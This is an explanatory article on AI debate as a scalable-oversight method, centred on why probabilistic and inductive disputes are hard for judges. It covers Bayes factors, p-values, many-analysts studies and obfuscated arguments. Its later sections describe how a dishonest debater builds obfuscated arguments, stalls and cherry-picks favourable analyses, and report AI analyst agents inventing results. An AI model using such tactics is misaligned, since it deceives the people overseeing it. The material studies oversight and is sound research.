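# AI debate about inductive and probabilistic inferences

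## How AI debate works, and why inferences are harder to debate than facts

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for people to answer or check unaided. Two AI systems argue about a question before a judge, who is a person or a weaker AI model. The judge picks a winner, and developers use the verdicts to train the debaters. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It has since become one of the main approaches to scalable oversight, the problem of giving accurate feedback to a system whose work is too difficult for its supervisors to evaluate on their own.

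AI debate was proposed to address a limit of training AI systems on human ratings. A person who cannot do a backflip can still tell whether a simulated robot has done a good one, so developers can train the robot on human ratings. But ratings stop helping when an answer contains a flaw too subtle for the rater to notice. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but the rater may be unable to tell whether the criticism is correct. Then someone has to look for flaws in the criticism, and so on. Irving and colleagues proposed turning this series of criticisms into a game and playing it to the end.

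### The game

Both debaters see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They take turns making short statements up to some limit. The judge then decides who won, following an instruction such as "the winner is whoever said the most useful true thing". One debater's win is the other's loss, and each is trained to win as often as possible.

Irving and colleagues base their case that debate would produce honest answers on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and not in others. Where it holds, a debater that has trained long enough should find that its best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. After training, the system can simply state its answer without a debate, because it has learned to give answers it could defend.

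Their example is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice, the first debater, says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge's opinion may have changed at every step. The debate ends when one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns. Neither debater has listed the beaches, the February temperatures or the merits of Hawaii. If Alice had switched to Hawaii halfway through, she would have lost, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska. The full reason for the right answer is an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, and the debate follows one path down it.

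The same trick works on long calculations. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers lie below some large bound, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too. Bob says which half, Alice splits that half again, and they continue until a single number remains, which the judge tests for primality. A range of a million numbers takes about twenty halvings, and apart from that test, the judge only has to add and subtract.

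*Subclaims* are the smaller claims that Alice offers in support of a larger one. A *decomposition* of a claim is a set of subclaims and a rule for how their truth values determine whether the claim is true. In the prime example, the rule is that the two halves must add up to the total. A *leaf claim* is a subclaim small enough for the judge to decide directly.

Irving and colleagues showed that, with perfect play, debate would let a judge who can only do quick computations settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory but possibly an astronomical amount of time. They offered this as an analogy, because the proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and the judge makes no errors. Real debaters have limited computing power, which a dishonest one can exploit with an *obfuscated argument*, an argument containing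 a flaw that neither side can find with a reasonable amount of work.

The verdicts matter mainly when taken together. Beth Barnes, who ran debates between people at OpenAI, told Filan (2021) in an interview that a single win is evidence for an answer only if the losing debater raised all the relevant criticisms, and that one cannot assume this until training has made both debaters good. She added that people need not judge every debate, since developers can train a model to imitate their judgments. But wrong verdicts may do more damage than this suggests. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) studied debaters who have to learn from the verdicts what the judge will accept. They constructed problems that a learner can master with a fixed number *d* of mistakes when every verdict is right, but on which *k* wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes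 that grows as *d* times *k*.

The only experiment in 2018 was a simple one in which the judge, a neural network, had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% when two debaters, one honest and one lying, committed to rival digits and took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. Later experiments used debates in ordinary language, with mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that human judges became more accurate after debate on questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries. In one setting with model judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%.

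### A dispute about a fact

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving et al., 2026) gives an example from software. One AI system, the author, writes a large pull request (a bundle of proposed changes to a program), and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The author traces the function line by line on that input and arrives at the right value. The reviewer then disputes one line of the trace, a call to a software library, claiming that the library doesn't behave as the author assumed. The author cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the documentation describes a different version from the one running in production.

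That is a leaf claim, so the judge looks up which version is installed and awards the win without reading the pull request, which the judge might not be able to follow.

Two things make this possible. First, there is a record of the installed version that neither debater can alter. Irving and colleagues insist on this condition because nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin is never revealed. Second, the debaters agree at each step on what follows from the next one. If the version matches the documentation, both accept that the library call does what the author says, the trace is right and the alleged bug is not there. The reviewer never concedes the version while arguing that the code is still probably wrong.

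### A dispute about an inference

Suppose researchers have published thirty studies of a drug, and the drug was effective in twenty of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a similar example, with two thirds of the studies favourable, for the claim that a majority of the scientific literature supports the drug. Debate handles this claim well because each study is a subclaim and the rule is a majority vote. If Alice is wrong about the majority, she must have misreported some of the studies, and Bob can show one of them to the judge.

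If the claim is instead "the drug works", two debaters can agree on every leaf claim and still disagree about the conclusion. Suppose Alice and Bob both accept that the researchers in all thirty studies did what they reported, that the figures are right and that twenty results were favourable. Alice concludes that the drug works. Bob concludes that it probably doesn't, because he thinks a useless drug could easily have produced a record like this one. He can't defend his conclusion by challenging a study, because he disputes none of them.

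They disagree about the rule that leads from "twenty of thirty" to "works". Theoretical work on debate generally takes that step as given. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) discusses a claim in quantitative social science that rests on the published papers in a field. The example supposes that we would believe the claim if a majority of the correct papers supported it, a supposition Bob rejects. The paper's protocol also assumes a simple rule that all parties accept at the outset.

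Bob could ask to debate the rule itself. When Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people, they added a question of this kind to every round, asking which answer to the main question is better given the subclaims and answers presented so far. Bob could raise his objection there, but that wouldn't give him a leaf the judge can check. In the next round, he and Alice would argue about how often useless drugs gather twenty favourable studies out of thirty, and each would support their opinion with more evidence, whose weight the other could dispute.

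Irving and colleagues recognised parts of this problem in their 2018 proposal. Debates stay short because a debater wins by refuting one of the opponent's points. They call this "subtle" when an argument combines many pieces of weak evidence, since Bob could refute one favourable study and leave nineteen unchallenged. They suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that a weak point is open to attack only if the debater who made it has overstated it. They also suggest that one debater summarise all the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. This works perfectly when the considerations combine by something like addition. The halving procedure can handle even the average of a large data set, though it requires extra rounds and a description of each subset in terms the judge understands. They leave open whether the approach works for evidence in general,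 and add that the judge may first have to understand how probabilistic reasoning works.

Their discussion of chance processes shows how checking one step at a time can mislead. If Alice reports the course of a random simulation, she can choose the noise so that each step looks ordinary but the final outcome is extremely improbable, and Bob may find no step to challenge.

### Deductive and inductive inference

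The two disputes differ in a way philosophers have long recognised, as deductive inferences differ from inductive ones. In a good *deductive* inference, true premises guarantee a true conclusion, while in a good *inductive* inference they support it to some degree, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* expresses as a probability between 0 and 1. The 2004 version of the entry gives examples. Every raven in a random sample of 3,200 is black, so probably all ravens are black. In a random sample of 400 voters, 62% favour a candidate, so with a probability of at least 95%, between 57% and 67% of all voters do. A jury inferring guilt from a patchwork of evidence, or a doctor inferring a disease from symptoms, is also making an inductive inference, though not from a simple count of cases.

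The important difference for debate is that new information can weaken an inductive argument but not a valid deductive one. Once a judge has confirmed that a deductive step is valid, they don't need to revisit it. An inductive argument can lose support even while all its premises stay true. If all 3,200 ravens turn out to come from one valley, each of them is still black, but the conclusion about ravens everywhere is much less secure. The prime count and the library dispute are deductive except for the look-up at the end. The drug dispute has an inductive step in the middle, which the judge still has to assess after checking all the studies.

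### Bayes' rule

The standard account of how far evidence should move an opinion is Bayes' rule. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

In symbols, for a claim H and evidence E:

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = P(H) / P(not-H) × P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)

where P(H | E) means the probability of H given E. The *prior* is the probability of the claim before one counts the evidence under discussion, P(H). The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. One common source for a prior is a *base rate*, the frequency with which claims of this kind turn out true in a relevant group, such as how common a disease is among patients like this one. A prior can also draw on other considerations, for instance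 whether anybody knows of a mechanism by which the drug could act.

To return to the drug example with invented numbers, suppose that one in five drugs that reach this stage of testing works, so the prior is 20% and the odds are 1 to 4. Suppose also that a study comes out favourable 60% of the time when a drug works and 20% of the time when it doesn't. The likelihood ratio of a favourable result is then 3. One favourable study multiplies the odds by 3, to 3 to 4, or about 43%, so the drug still probably doesn't work. A second favourable study, if it is independent of the first, multiplies the odds by 3 again, to 9 to 4, or about 69%.

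The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry stresses that the evidence enters this calculation only through the likelihood ratio, and that the only other input is the prior. So if Alice and Bob agree on the studies, weigh the same two possibilities and do the arithmetic correctly, any remaining disagreement must be about the prior or the likelihood ratio. A judge can easily check that 1/4 times 3 is 3/4. The 20% figure for useless drugs is harder to check because it comes from experience with many other drugs, and no report of a single trial contains it.

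### Two ways of knowing

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano worked from the hypothesis that there are broadly two ways to know something. One is step-by-step reasoning about what follows from what, as in logic or computation. The other is learning from data and generalizing, as in pattern matching and Bayesian updating. They write that debate "focuses on verifying things via step-by-step reasoning".

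They think the gap is wide in practice. Experts have good grounds for 90% confidence in far more cases than they could, in reasonable time, write out an argument that a layperson could verify at every step. Experts think with concepts that laypeople lack, and may trust those concepts because they have worked before, with no simpler principle to derive them from.

Barnes gave Filan an example from physics. One debater says that using conservation of energy gives the right answer more often on a certain type of problem, and the other says that using forces is more reliable. Neither has a proof, and both rely on their experience with many past problems. In principle, they could use the halving procedure. The first debater would claim that the energy method did better in each half of the past problems, and the opponent would pick a half to contest. Barnes considered this impractical because a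 rule of thumb may rest on all the data a model has ever seen, and the debaters would have to go back through it every time such a dispute came up.

This matters more if AI systems are ahead of people because of what they have learned about the world, and not mainly because they calculate better. Lechner and colleagues suspect that the advantage does lie more in facts that the systems have learned and people have not. Their example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It appears to solve problems that are intractable in the worst case, and they think it does so by having learned which cases tend to occur in nature. They argue from complexity theory rather than from measurements, so how much of the advantage comes from such knowledge remains a guess. Barnes and Christiano say debate was not built to check this kind of knowledge.

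Barnes described to Filan one possible supplement to debate, called imitative generalization. Developers would search for a written hypothesis about how the world works. People, with help from debate, would judge how plausible each candidate is before considering the data (the prior in Bayes' rule) and how probable it makes each item of data (the likelihoods). The search would go through the data once, and later debates could cite the winning text, so debaters could settle the dispute over energy and forces by looking up such problems in it. Barnes said that nobody had a version that seemed likely to work. The hypothesis "copy whatever this neural network outputs" fits the data very well, but the judge learns nothing from it. She also thought that writing out all of AlphaFold's knowledge as text would be horribly inefficient, and that no person could follow the result.

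## How the same evidence can support different conclusions

Alice and Bob accept all thirty studies of the drug but disagree about what the studies show. A unit for the strength of evidence helps us see how much two such people can disagree.

### Weight of evidence

The standard unit comes from codebreaking. During the Second World War, Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good had to combine many small clues about German ciphers, and they did it by adding up scores. Good, in *Weight of Evidence*, defines the score that evidence E gives to a claim H as the logarithm of a ratio:

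W(H : E) = log [ P(E | H) / P(E | not-H) ]

The ratio in the brackets is the *Bayes factor*. If H and its rival each give the evidence a definite probability, the Bayes factor is the likelihood ratio. But "the drug works" covers both a slight benefit and a large one, and the evidence has a different probability under each. The Bayes factor then averages over the possibilities, weighting each by its plausibility.

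Logarithms turn the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition. In Good's words, "initial log-odds plus weight of evidence = final log-odds". Turing called the unit for base-10 logarithms a ban, and a tenth of it a deciban. A Bayes factor of 10 is 10 decibans, a factor of 2 is about 3, and a factor of about 5/4 is one deciban. Good thought a deciban was roughly the smallest difference in evidence that people can perceive.

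His example is a die that is either fair or loaded to land on six a third of the time. A six is twice as probable with the loaded die, so each six adds 3 decibans to the case for loading. Any other number is 4/5 as probable with the loaded die, so it subtracts 1 deciban. Two people watching the throws have nothing to argue about, because they know exactly how probable each result is on either hypothesis.

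Nobody knows that about the drug. On the invented figures used earlier (60% of studies favourable if the drug works, 20% if it doesn't), a favourable study is worth 4.8 decibans and an unfavourable one takes away 3.0. Twenty favourable and ten unfavourable studies add up to about 65 decibans, a Bayes factor of 3.4 million. Suppose that is Alice's calculation. Bob accepts the 60%, but thinks a useless drug would collect favourable studies 55% of the time, because researchers often leave disappointing results unpublished. On his figures the thirty studies add up to 2.4 decibans, a Bayes factor of less than 2. If both start from a prior of 20%, Alice ends up practically certain that the drug works and Bob ends up at 30%. They differ over a single number. (Both sums treat the studies as independent. Otherwise, as *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019) sets out,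 one has to weigh each study given the ones before it.)

Agreement on all the numbers wouldn't guarantee a correct verdict either. Turing proved that evidence favours the truth on average, but its weight varies widely. Good considers evidence whose weight follows a bell curve, with an average of 16 decibans (a factor of 40) in favour of the truth. One time in six, it favours the truth by a factor of less than 2.5. One time in 740, it favours the falsehood by more than 100 to 1.

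### How much evidence there is

John Maynard Keynes had earlier used the word "weight" for something else. In *The Weight of Arguments*, a chapter of his *Treatise on Probability* (1921), he observed that new evidence can raise or lower the probability of a conclusion, but either way it gives the conclusion a more substantial basis, which he called the weight of the argument. An untested drug and a drug with a hundred evenly balanced trials might both have a 50% chance of working, but the second estimate has far more weight in Keynes's sense.

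Good didn't think much of the idea, and compared it to weighing the documents on which the evidence is printed. But he suggested measuring it by adding up the decibans and ignoring their signs. On Alice's figures, the thirty studies then contain about 125 decibans of evidence, and on Bob's about 13. Bob is therefore saying that the studies contain hardly any evidence, not that the evidence for and against cancels out. A judge who hears only "30%" can't tell which he means. The difference matters because one good trial could easily change a conclusion that rests on 13 decibans. In the discussion printed with Good's paper, the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld suggested that Keynes was looking for a rule about when to stop gathering evidence. Good replied that when to stop also depends on what is at stake. Two debaters could therefore agree on a probability and still disagree about whether the judge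 should act on it yet.

### What a p-value of 0.05 is worth

Studies usually report p-values rather than Bayes factors. A *p-value* is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the actual one if the drug has no effect. Suppose a trial of Alice's drug reports p = 0.05. Many readers take this to mean the odds are about 20 to 1 against the drug being useless. Good lists this reading as a familiar fallacy committed by reputable scientists.

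Sellke, Bayarri and Berger (2001), in *Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses*, give a formula for the largest Bayes factor that a p-value can reasonably support:

largest Bayes factor = 1 / (−e × p × ln p), for p below 1/e

For p = 0.05, ln p is −2.996, and e × 0.05 × 2.996 is 0.407. One divided by 0.407 is about 2.5.

One way to derive the formula is to compare how p-values are distributed under each hypothesis. If the drug does nothing, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally probable, so the density is 1 everywhere. If the drug works, small p-values are more common. A simple family of curves for this case has density ξp^(ξ−1), where ξ lies between 0 and 1 and a smaller ξ puts more of the p-values near zero. The height of the curve at 0.05 is the Bayes factor in favour of the drug. It is greatest when ξ = −1/ln p, about 0.33, and substituting that value into the density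 gives the formula. So 2.5 is the largest Bayes factor that any curve in this family gives at p = 0.05.

A Bayes factor of 2.5 is weak evidence. If one in five drugs of a certain type works, a Bayes factor of 2.5 raises the probability that a particular one works from 20% to 38%. For comparison, *A scale of interpretation for likelihood ratios and Bayes factors* (2022) notes that the statistician Richard Royall called a likelihood ratio of 8 "fairly strong" evidence and a ratio of 32 "strong". A p-value of 0.01 corresponds to a Bayes factor of at most 8, and a p-value of 0.001 to at most 53.

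Alice could get slightly more by choosing the alternative hypothesis to suit the data. Sellke and colleagues simulated a long series of drug trials in which half the drugs had a negligible effect, and looked at the trials with p-values between 0.04 and 0.05. Such a p-value was at most 3.7 times more probable for a working drug than for a useless one, and the ratio was highest when the drug's true effect was two standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of the chance fluctuations in a trial's estimate). With a true effect of half a standard error, the p-value was about equally probable either way. With a true effect of four standard errors, it was less probable than for a useless drug, because a drug that powerful would normally produce a much smaller p-value. So the same result can be evidence for the drug, evidence against it or neither, depending on how large an effect "the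 drug works" is taken to mean.

Good takes this further with an urn of 100 balls, some black and some white. The hypothesis is that there are 50 of each. Someone draws a ball 90,000 times, putting it back each time, and gets black 45,300 times. The p-value is 0.0455, so by the usual convention they should reject the hypothesis. But the nearest alternative is 51 black balls, which would give about 45,900 black draws. The result is over 400 times more probable with 50 black balls than with 51, and it is even less probable with any other number.

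Alice might object that the trial had an 80% chance of reaching p < 0.05 if the drug worked and only a 5% chance if it didn't, so the result favours the drug by 16 to 1. *Rejection odds and rejection ratios* (Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues, 2016) explains that this is the right calculation before the trial. Once the p-value is known, the right figure is the Bayes factor for that p-value. Sellke and colleagues call it an egregious mistake to replace "p = 0.049" with "p is below 0.05". A judge who knows this can decide between 16 and 2.5 by reading the trial report. But the report doesn't give the probable size of the effect if the drug works, so Alice and Bob can still disagree about that.

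### From the result to the claim

Even an undisputed Bayes factor may measure the evidence for the wrong claim. *The ultimate issue error in scientific inference* (2024) compares the problem to a fingerprint match. A match that would occur by chance once in a million is strong evidence that the accused left the print. It is much weaker evidence that the accused committed the crime, because that conclusion also depends on motive, the alibi and the chance of a laboratory error. If the laboratory reports a false match once in a thousand cases, the likelihood ratio can't be much more than a thousand, however rare the print is.

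A drug trial compares two groups of patients, but the judge may want to know whether the drug would help a particular patient. If the volunteers were all under 65 and the patient is 80, the debaters can agree about the trial and disagree about how far its result applies to that patient. The record includes the ages but may not include evidence of how much age changes the drug's effect.

They can also disagree about how to get a result from the raw data. Suppose some patients stopped taking the drug halfway through. Leaving them out makes the drug look better than it is if they stopped because it made them ill, but may do little harm if they stopped because they moved house. The statistical model raises similar questions, such as which differences between patients to adjust for. These choices can change the result. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) cites earlier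 studies in which the estimated effect of a drug on the same medical outcome changed direction depending on the study design and the database.

### Many analysts, one dataset

Several groups of researchers have measured how much these choices matter by giving many experts the same data and the same question. In the first such study, *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The data covered 2,053 players from the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain, and 3,147 referees. It included the number of games and red cards for each of 146,028 player-referee pairs. Two raters who didn't know the purpose of the study had scored the players' skin tone from photographs.

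Twenty teams found a statistically significant tendency for referees to give dark-skinned players more red cards, and nine did not. The estimates ranged from an odds ratio of 0.89 (slightly fewer red cards for dark-skinned players) to 2.93 (nearly three times the odds), with a median of 1.31. This range somewhat exaggerates the disagreement, because 22 of the 29 estimates lay between 1.1 and 1.5, no team found a significant effect in the opposite direction, and the highest estimate had an uncertainty range of 0.11 to 78.66. But a judge who heard from only one team, picked at random, would have had a 31% chance of hearing that there was no significant effect.

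The project included something like a debate. Teams criticised one another's methods before anyone saw the others' results, and could then revise their own. Later they discussed all the results by email. A judge could check some of the points they raised. The dataset gave each player's club and league at the time of data collection, not at the time of each red card, and many players had moved in between. Anyone could confirm this from the description of the data. Ten teams had adjusted for club or league, so the organisers asked them to rerun their analyses without these variables. Another team found that five unusual data points strongly influenced its result. Other teams tested their own analyses for the same problem and didn't find it.

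The organisers let the ten teams decide whether to change their final models in light of the fact about clubs and leagues, and several of those models still adjusted for league. Most of the other choices were also matters of judgment. The 29 teams used 21 different combinations of adjustments. Some treated each red card as an independent event, while others allowed in various ways for some referees being stricter than others. Of the 15 teams that modelled differences between players or referees as random variation, 12 found a significant effect. Of the eight that instead widened their margins of error, four found one.

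The better analysts disagreed too, so a judge couldn't simply defer to them. The estimates of the nine most experienced teams varied about as much as the others'. Methods that other experts rated highly gave much the same range of results as methods they rated poorly. The teams' initial opinions about the referees didn't predict their results either. Discussion did bring opinions closer together. By the end, 78% of the analysts agreed that dark-skinned players get more red cards and that the reason is unknown. On average, the analysts leaned slightly against the conclusion that referees' bias was the likely cause.

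Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues ran a larger study in which seventy teams analyzed brain scans of 108 people deciding whether to accept gambles, a dataset described in *fMRI data of mixed gambles*. The teams answered nine yes-or-no questions about whether a particular brain region was active in relation to some feature of the task. According to *The Failure of Blobology*, a critical commentary, the share of teams answering yes ranged from about 6% on some questions to 84% on another. On five of the nine, a substantial minority of 22% to 37% answered yes. The commentary attributes some of this disagreement to the yes-or-no format, which turns small differences near a threshold into opposite answers. Analysts of brain data don't always disagree so much. In *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, a report on 38 analyses of scans made with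 infrared light, at least 80% of the groups agreed on five of seven hypotheses. They agreed less on hypotheses that had weak or inconsistent support from earlier research.

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) gave 73 teams, 161 researchers in all, survey data from many countries and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The estimates ranged from large negative to large positive effects. Some teams drew more than one conclusion. Of the 89 conclusions, 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it and 12 were that the data couldn't test it. To find the causes of the variation, the organisers recorded the choices each team made in designing its tests. They expected these choices to explain most of the variation, but the choices explained very little of it. A debate that goes through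 two analyses choice by choice might therefore not show the judge why they differ, even if it covers all the main choices.

The conclusions may have differed partly because the hypothesis didn't specify what counts as immigration or as support. In their *Reply to Engzell* (2023), Breznau and Rinke agreed with a critic that researchers need to specify hypotheses, measurements and causal assumptions more carefully. Debaters could do that before they start, but studies with AI analysts suggest that it wouldn't be enough.

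### AI analysts

Bertran and colleagues gave three datasets, including the football data, to AI agents built on four language models from 2025. They specified in advance the quantity each agent had to estimate. In 4,946 runs, the agents cleaned the data, chose a statistical model and wrote a report without human help. Another AI model audited each run and rejected a third of them for faults such as invented results, estimates of the wrong quantity and missing margins of error. A judge with access to the code and logs could check for all of these faults.

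On a question about television news and political views, the approved runs still produced estimates ranging from negative to positive, depending on the number of adjustments, the type of regression, and how each run calculated margins of error and combined survey years. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) reports that results can differ even between runs of the same model with identical settings.

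The agents' instructions also affected their conclusions. Bertran and colleagues told some agents that the hypothesis was implausible and others to search hard for an analysis that supported it. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed between these two groups by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. The auditor rejected more than half of the runs in which agents were told to look for support and a little over a fifth of the rest, which narrowed the gap but didn't close it. A debater in AI debate also has a reason to search for favorable analyses, because its reward depends on winning. It could run a thousand defensible analyses and show the judge the most favorable one. The opponent could do the same, and the judge would then have two defensible analyses with opposite conclusions.

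The evidence on whether an analyst's opinion has the same effect is mixed. In Bertran and colleagues' experiment, agents told only that the hypothesis was plausible differed modestly from those told only that it was implausible. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reports a stronger effect. In four fields, from political science to biology, agents with opposite prior beliefs explored different sets of analyses and often reached opposite conclusions from the same data. It also reports that human researchers opposed to immigration tended to find that immigration reduces support for the welfare state, while those in favour tended to find the opposite. Bertran and colleagues fixed the quantity to estimate, which leaves less room for opinions to influence the result, but it isn't clear that this explains the difference between the two studies.

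Debaters would have less to dispute if they agreed on a method before seeing the results, though they would then have to argue about the method. When Bertran and colleagues gave their agents the written method of one of the human teams in the football study, and let them depart from it where they saw good reason, the agents' estimates clustered around that team's result. Debaters also couldn't list every choice in advance. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), about a third of the 1,120 analytic decisions that Bertran and colleagues identified in one exercise fell outside their standard checklist, and in one example such a decision changed the conclusion.

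### Debaters who can only reveal facts

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies a mathematical model called feature debate, in which the judge always knows exactly how much each piece of evidence is worth.

In the model, the world is a long list of features, each a number between 0 and 1. The question is about some quantity between 0 and 1 that depends on the features, such as the probability that a claim is true. Both debaters know all the features. Each states an answer, and then they take turns revealing one feature at a time until each has revealed N. They don't lie, because the judge can check any one feature and penalise a liar. The judge starts with the correct prior over all possible worlds and updates it by Bayes' rule after each revelation. At the end, each debater loses points for the distance between their own answer and the judge's estimate,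 and gains points for the opponent's distance.

The judge's one weakness is treating the revealed features as if nobody had selected them, although each debater chooses those that help their own side.

If the answer depends on N features or fewer, debate works perfectly. Either debater can reveal all the relevant features whatever the other does, so the best strategy is to give the true answer. With one more relevant feature, this is no longer guaranteed. The worst-case error can then be 1, the largest possible, and on some questions the average error is 1/2.

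Kovařík and Carey describe three kinds of question that cause trouble, including questions on which one side needs a much longer argument than the other. If a machine works only when all its parts are sound, the debater who correctly says it works has to show the judge every part, while the opponent can talk about something else until time runs out. If sound parts are rare in the judge's experience, one unseen part is enough to keep the judge convinced that the machine is broken.

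On some questions, the judge can't form a stable opinion until they have seen every fact. Suppose a signal passes through a row of switches, each of which either reverses it or leaves it alone, and the question is whether it comes out reversed. If each switch is equally likely to do either, the judge stays at 50% until they have seen every switch. If switches rarely reverse the signal, the judge is confident throughout but changes sides whenever a debater reveals one that does.

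The third kind lets a dishonest debater stall. For example, the dishonest debater reveals that the laboratory's freezer broke down during the trial, and the honest one has to use a turn to reveal that the staff had already moved the samples. Both facts are true, but together they don't change the conclusion. Some distractions take several turns to answer.

The model is more favourable when the features are independent pieces of evidence for or against a claim. Each piece has a fixed weight in Good's sense, and the judge adds up the weights. Each debater's best strategy is to present their N strongest items, and the judge's final error, in decibans, is the difference between the total weights of the evidence that the two sides did not present.

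A judge who hears only some of the evidence can reach a very different conclusion from one who hears all of it. Suppose the prior odds are even, and the evidence consists of two items worth 6 decibans each for a claim and twelve items worth 2 decibans each against it. The total is 12 decibans against the claim, which makes it about 6% probable. If each debater can present only two items, the judge hears 12 decibans in favour and 4 against, and concludes that the claim is 86% probable, even though neither debater has lied and the judge has weighed every item correctly. If each debater could present up to twelve items, the judge would hear all the evidence and arrive at the correct 6%.

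Kovařík and Carey suggest that a debate is probably not tracking the truth if it matters a lot which debater speaks last. This test would expose the problem with the switches, but not the one in the last example, where the order of speaking makes no difference. Knowing how many items exist is a better safeguard there. If the debaters present their strongest items first, no remaining item is stronger than the last one its side presented, so the judge can work out how far the unheard evidence could move the conclusion. Short debates can also be accurate if the importance of the features falls off quickly. In one version of the model, each feature matters at most half as much as the one before, and each turn reveals one more binary digit of a feature. Nine turns per side are then enough to bring the error below an eighth of the range of possible answers.

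These results don't cover the dispute between Alice and Bob. A judge with the correct prior over all possible worlds knows how often useless drugs collect twenty favourable studies out of thirty, so the debaters have no reason to argue about it. Kovařík and Carey leave to future work the case where the judge's prior is wrong. They also point out that their debaters can't make general claims, such as "this brown patch is the dog's ear", which commit the speaker to further details that an opponent can test. They consider such commitments critical to the success of debate.

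## Why breaking an argument into steps can fail

Real debaters, unlike those in Kovařík and Carey's model, can make general claims and defend them with subclaims. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano tested how well this works when the judge knows less than the debaters.

### Debates about physics

The debaters were people, and the questions were physics problems about things like an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The researchers hired the first judges online, but these judges were often inattentive or reasoned poorly, so later judges had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions on a screening test correctly. They also had to get at least one easy physics problem wrong, which excluded people who might have solved the debate problems unaided.

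Barnes and Christiano changed the debate rules to stop several ordinary ways a dishonest debater could cheat. Debaters could dodge questions, so the new rules made both sides state explicit claims and object to particular ones, and each round dealt with a single disputed claim. Debaters could also say something vague and reinterpret it later, so the rules let the opponent question one of the speaker's teammates, who had seen the debate only up to that statement. (With AI debaters, a saved copy of the speaker would answer.) Debaters could return to the same question forever, so they lost a little of their score when they chose the next topic. The rules also let debaters state probabilities, including probabilities conditional on earlier answers.

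Even after all these changes, the dishonest debater could often build an obfuscated argument, which had many steps but only a few false ones. Both debaters knew that the conclusion was wrong, but neither knew which steps were false.

### How to build an obfuscated argument

Suppose Alice has to defend an answer that may be false. She looks for a subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if her answer is wrong. It must sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough that assuming it would help her if it were false. She claims that the subclaim is true and that it implies her answer. When Bob disputes one of these two claims, she defends it in the same way. After many rounds, either she is defending something true, or she has collected enough false assumptions to support almost any conclusion.

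Barnes and Christiano also give a version in formal logic, where one can see exactly where the flaw goes. "If X, then Y" counts as false only when X is true and Y is false. Alice has to defend a false claim F. She picks some claim A with a 50% chance of being true, and asserts two things: A, and "if A, then F". Together they prove F. Since F is false, exactly one of them is false, but Bob can't tell which without knowing whether A is true. Alice then supports the first assertion with a new 50% claim, B, and the second with another, C. That produces four leaf claims:

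| Leaf claim | When it is false |
|---|---|
| If B, then A | A is false and B is true |
| If (if B, then A), then A | A is false and B is false |
| If C, then (if A, then F) | A is true and C is true |
| If (if C, then (if A, then F)), then (if A, then F) | A is true and C is false |

Exactly one of the four leaves is false, and if A, B and C are independent, each leaf has a 25% chance of being the false one. Every further round doubles the number of leaves without adding another false one. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 leaves, so a judge who checks one at random has a 99.9% chance of finding it true.

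The other illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. The question is whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater runs a test that detects composite numbers and gives a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't reliably say which without being able to factor RSA-2048, which cryptographers chose because it is hard to factor. Halving the range settled the count of primes because Bob could count the primes in each half, but it fails here because he can't find the factors.

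The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest argument, that it contains a mistake they can't locate. In both cases, the judge sees a long argument, one debater who trusts every step and another who thinks a few steps are probably wrong. Checking a few steps rarely shows the judge which argument is honest, because almost all the steps in the dishonest argument are true, as are all the steps in the honest one.

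Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would fool a judge. The honest debater could explain that checking the proof is much easier than factoring the number, so if nobody has found a mistake in the proof, there probably isn't one. They found no similar clue in the physics debates, and report that they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied. They didn't test systematically whether other experts could find the flaws.

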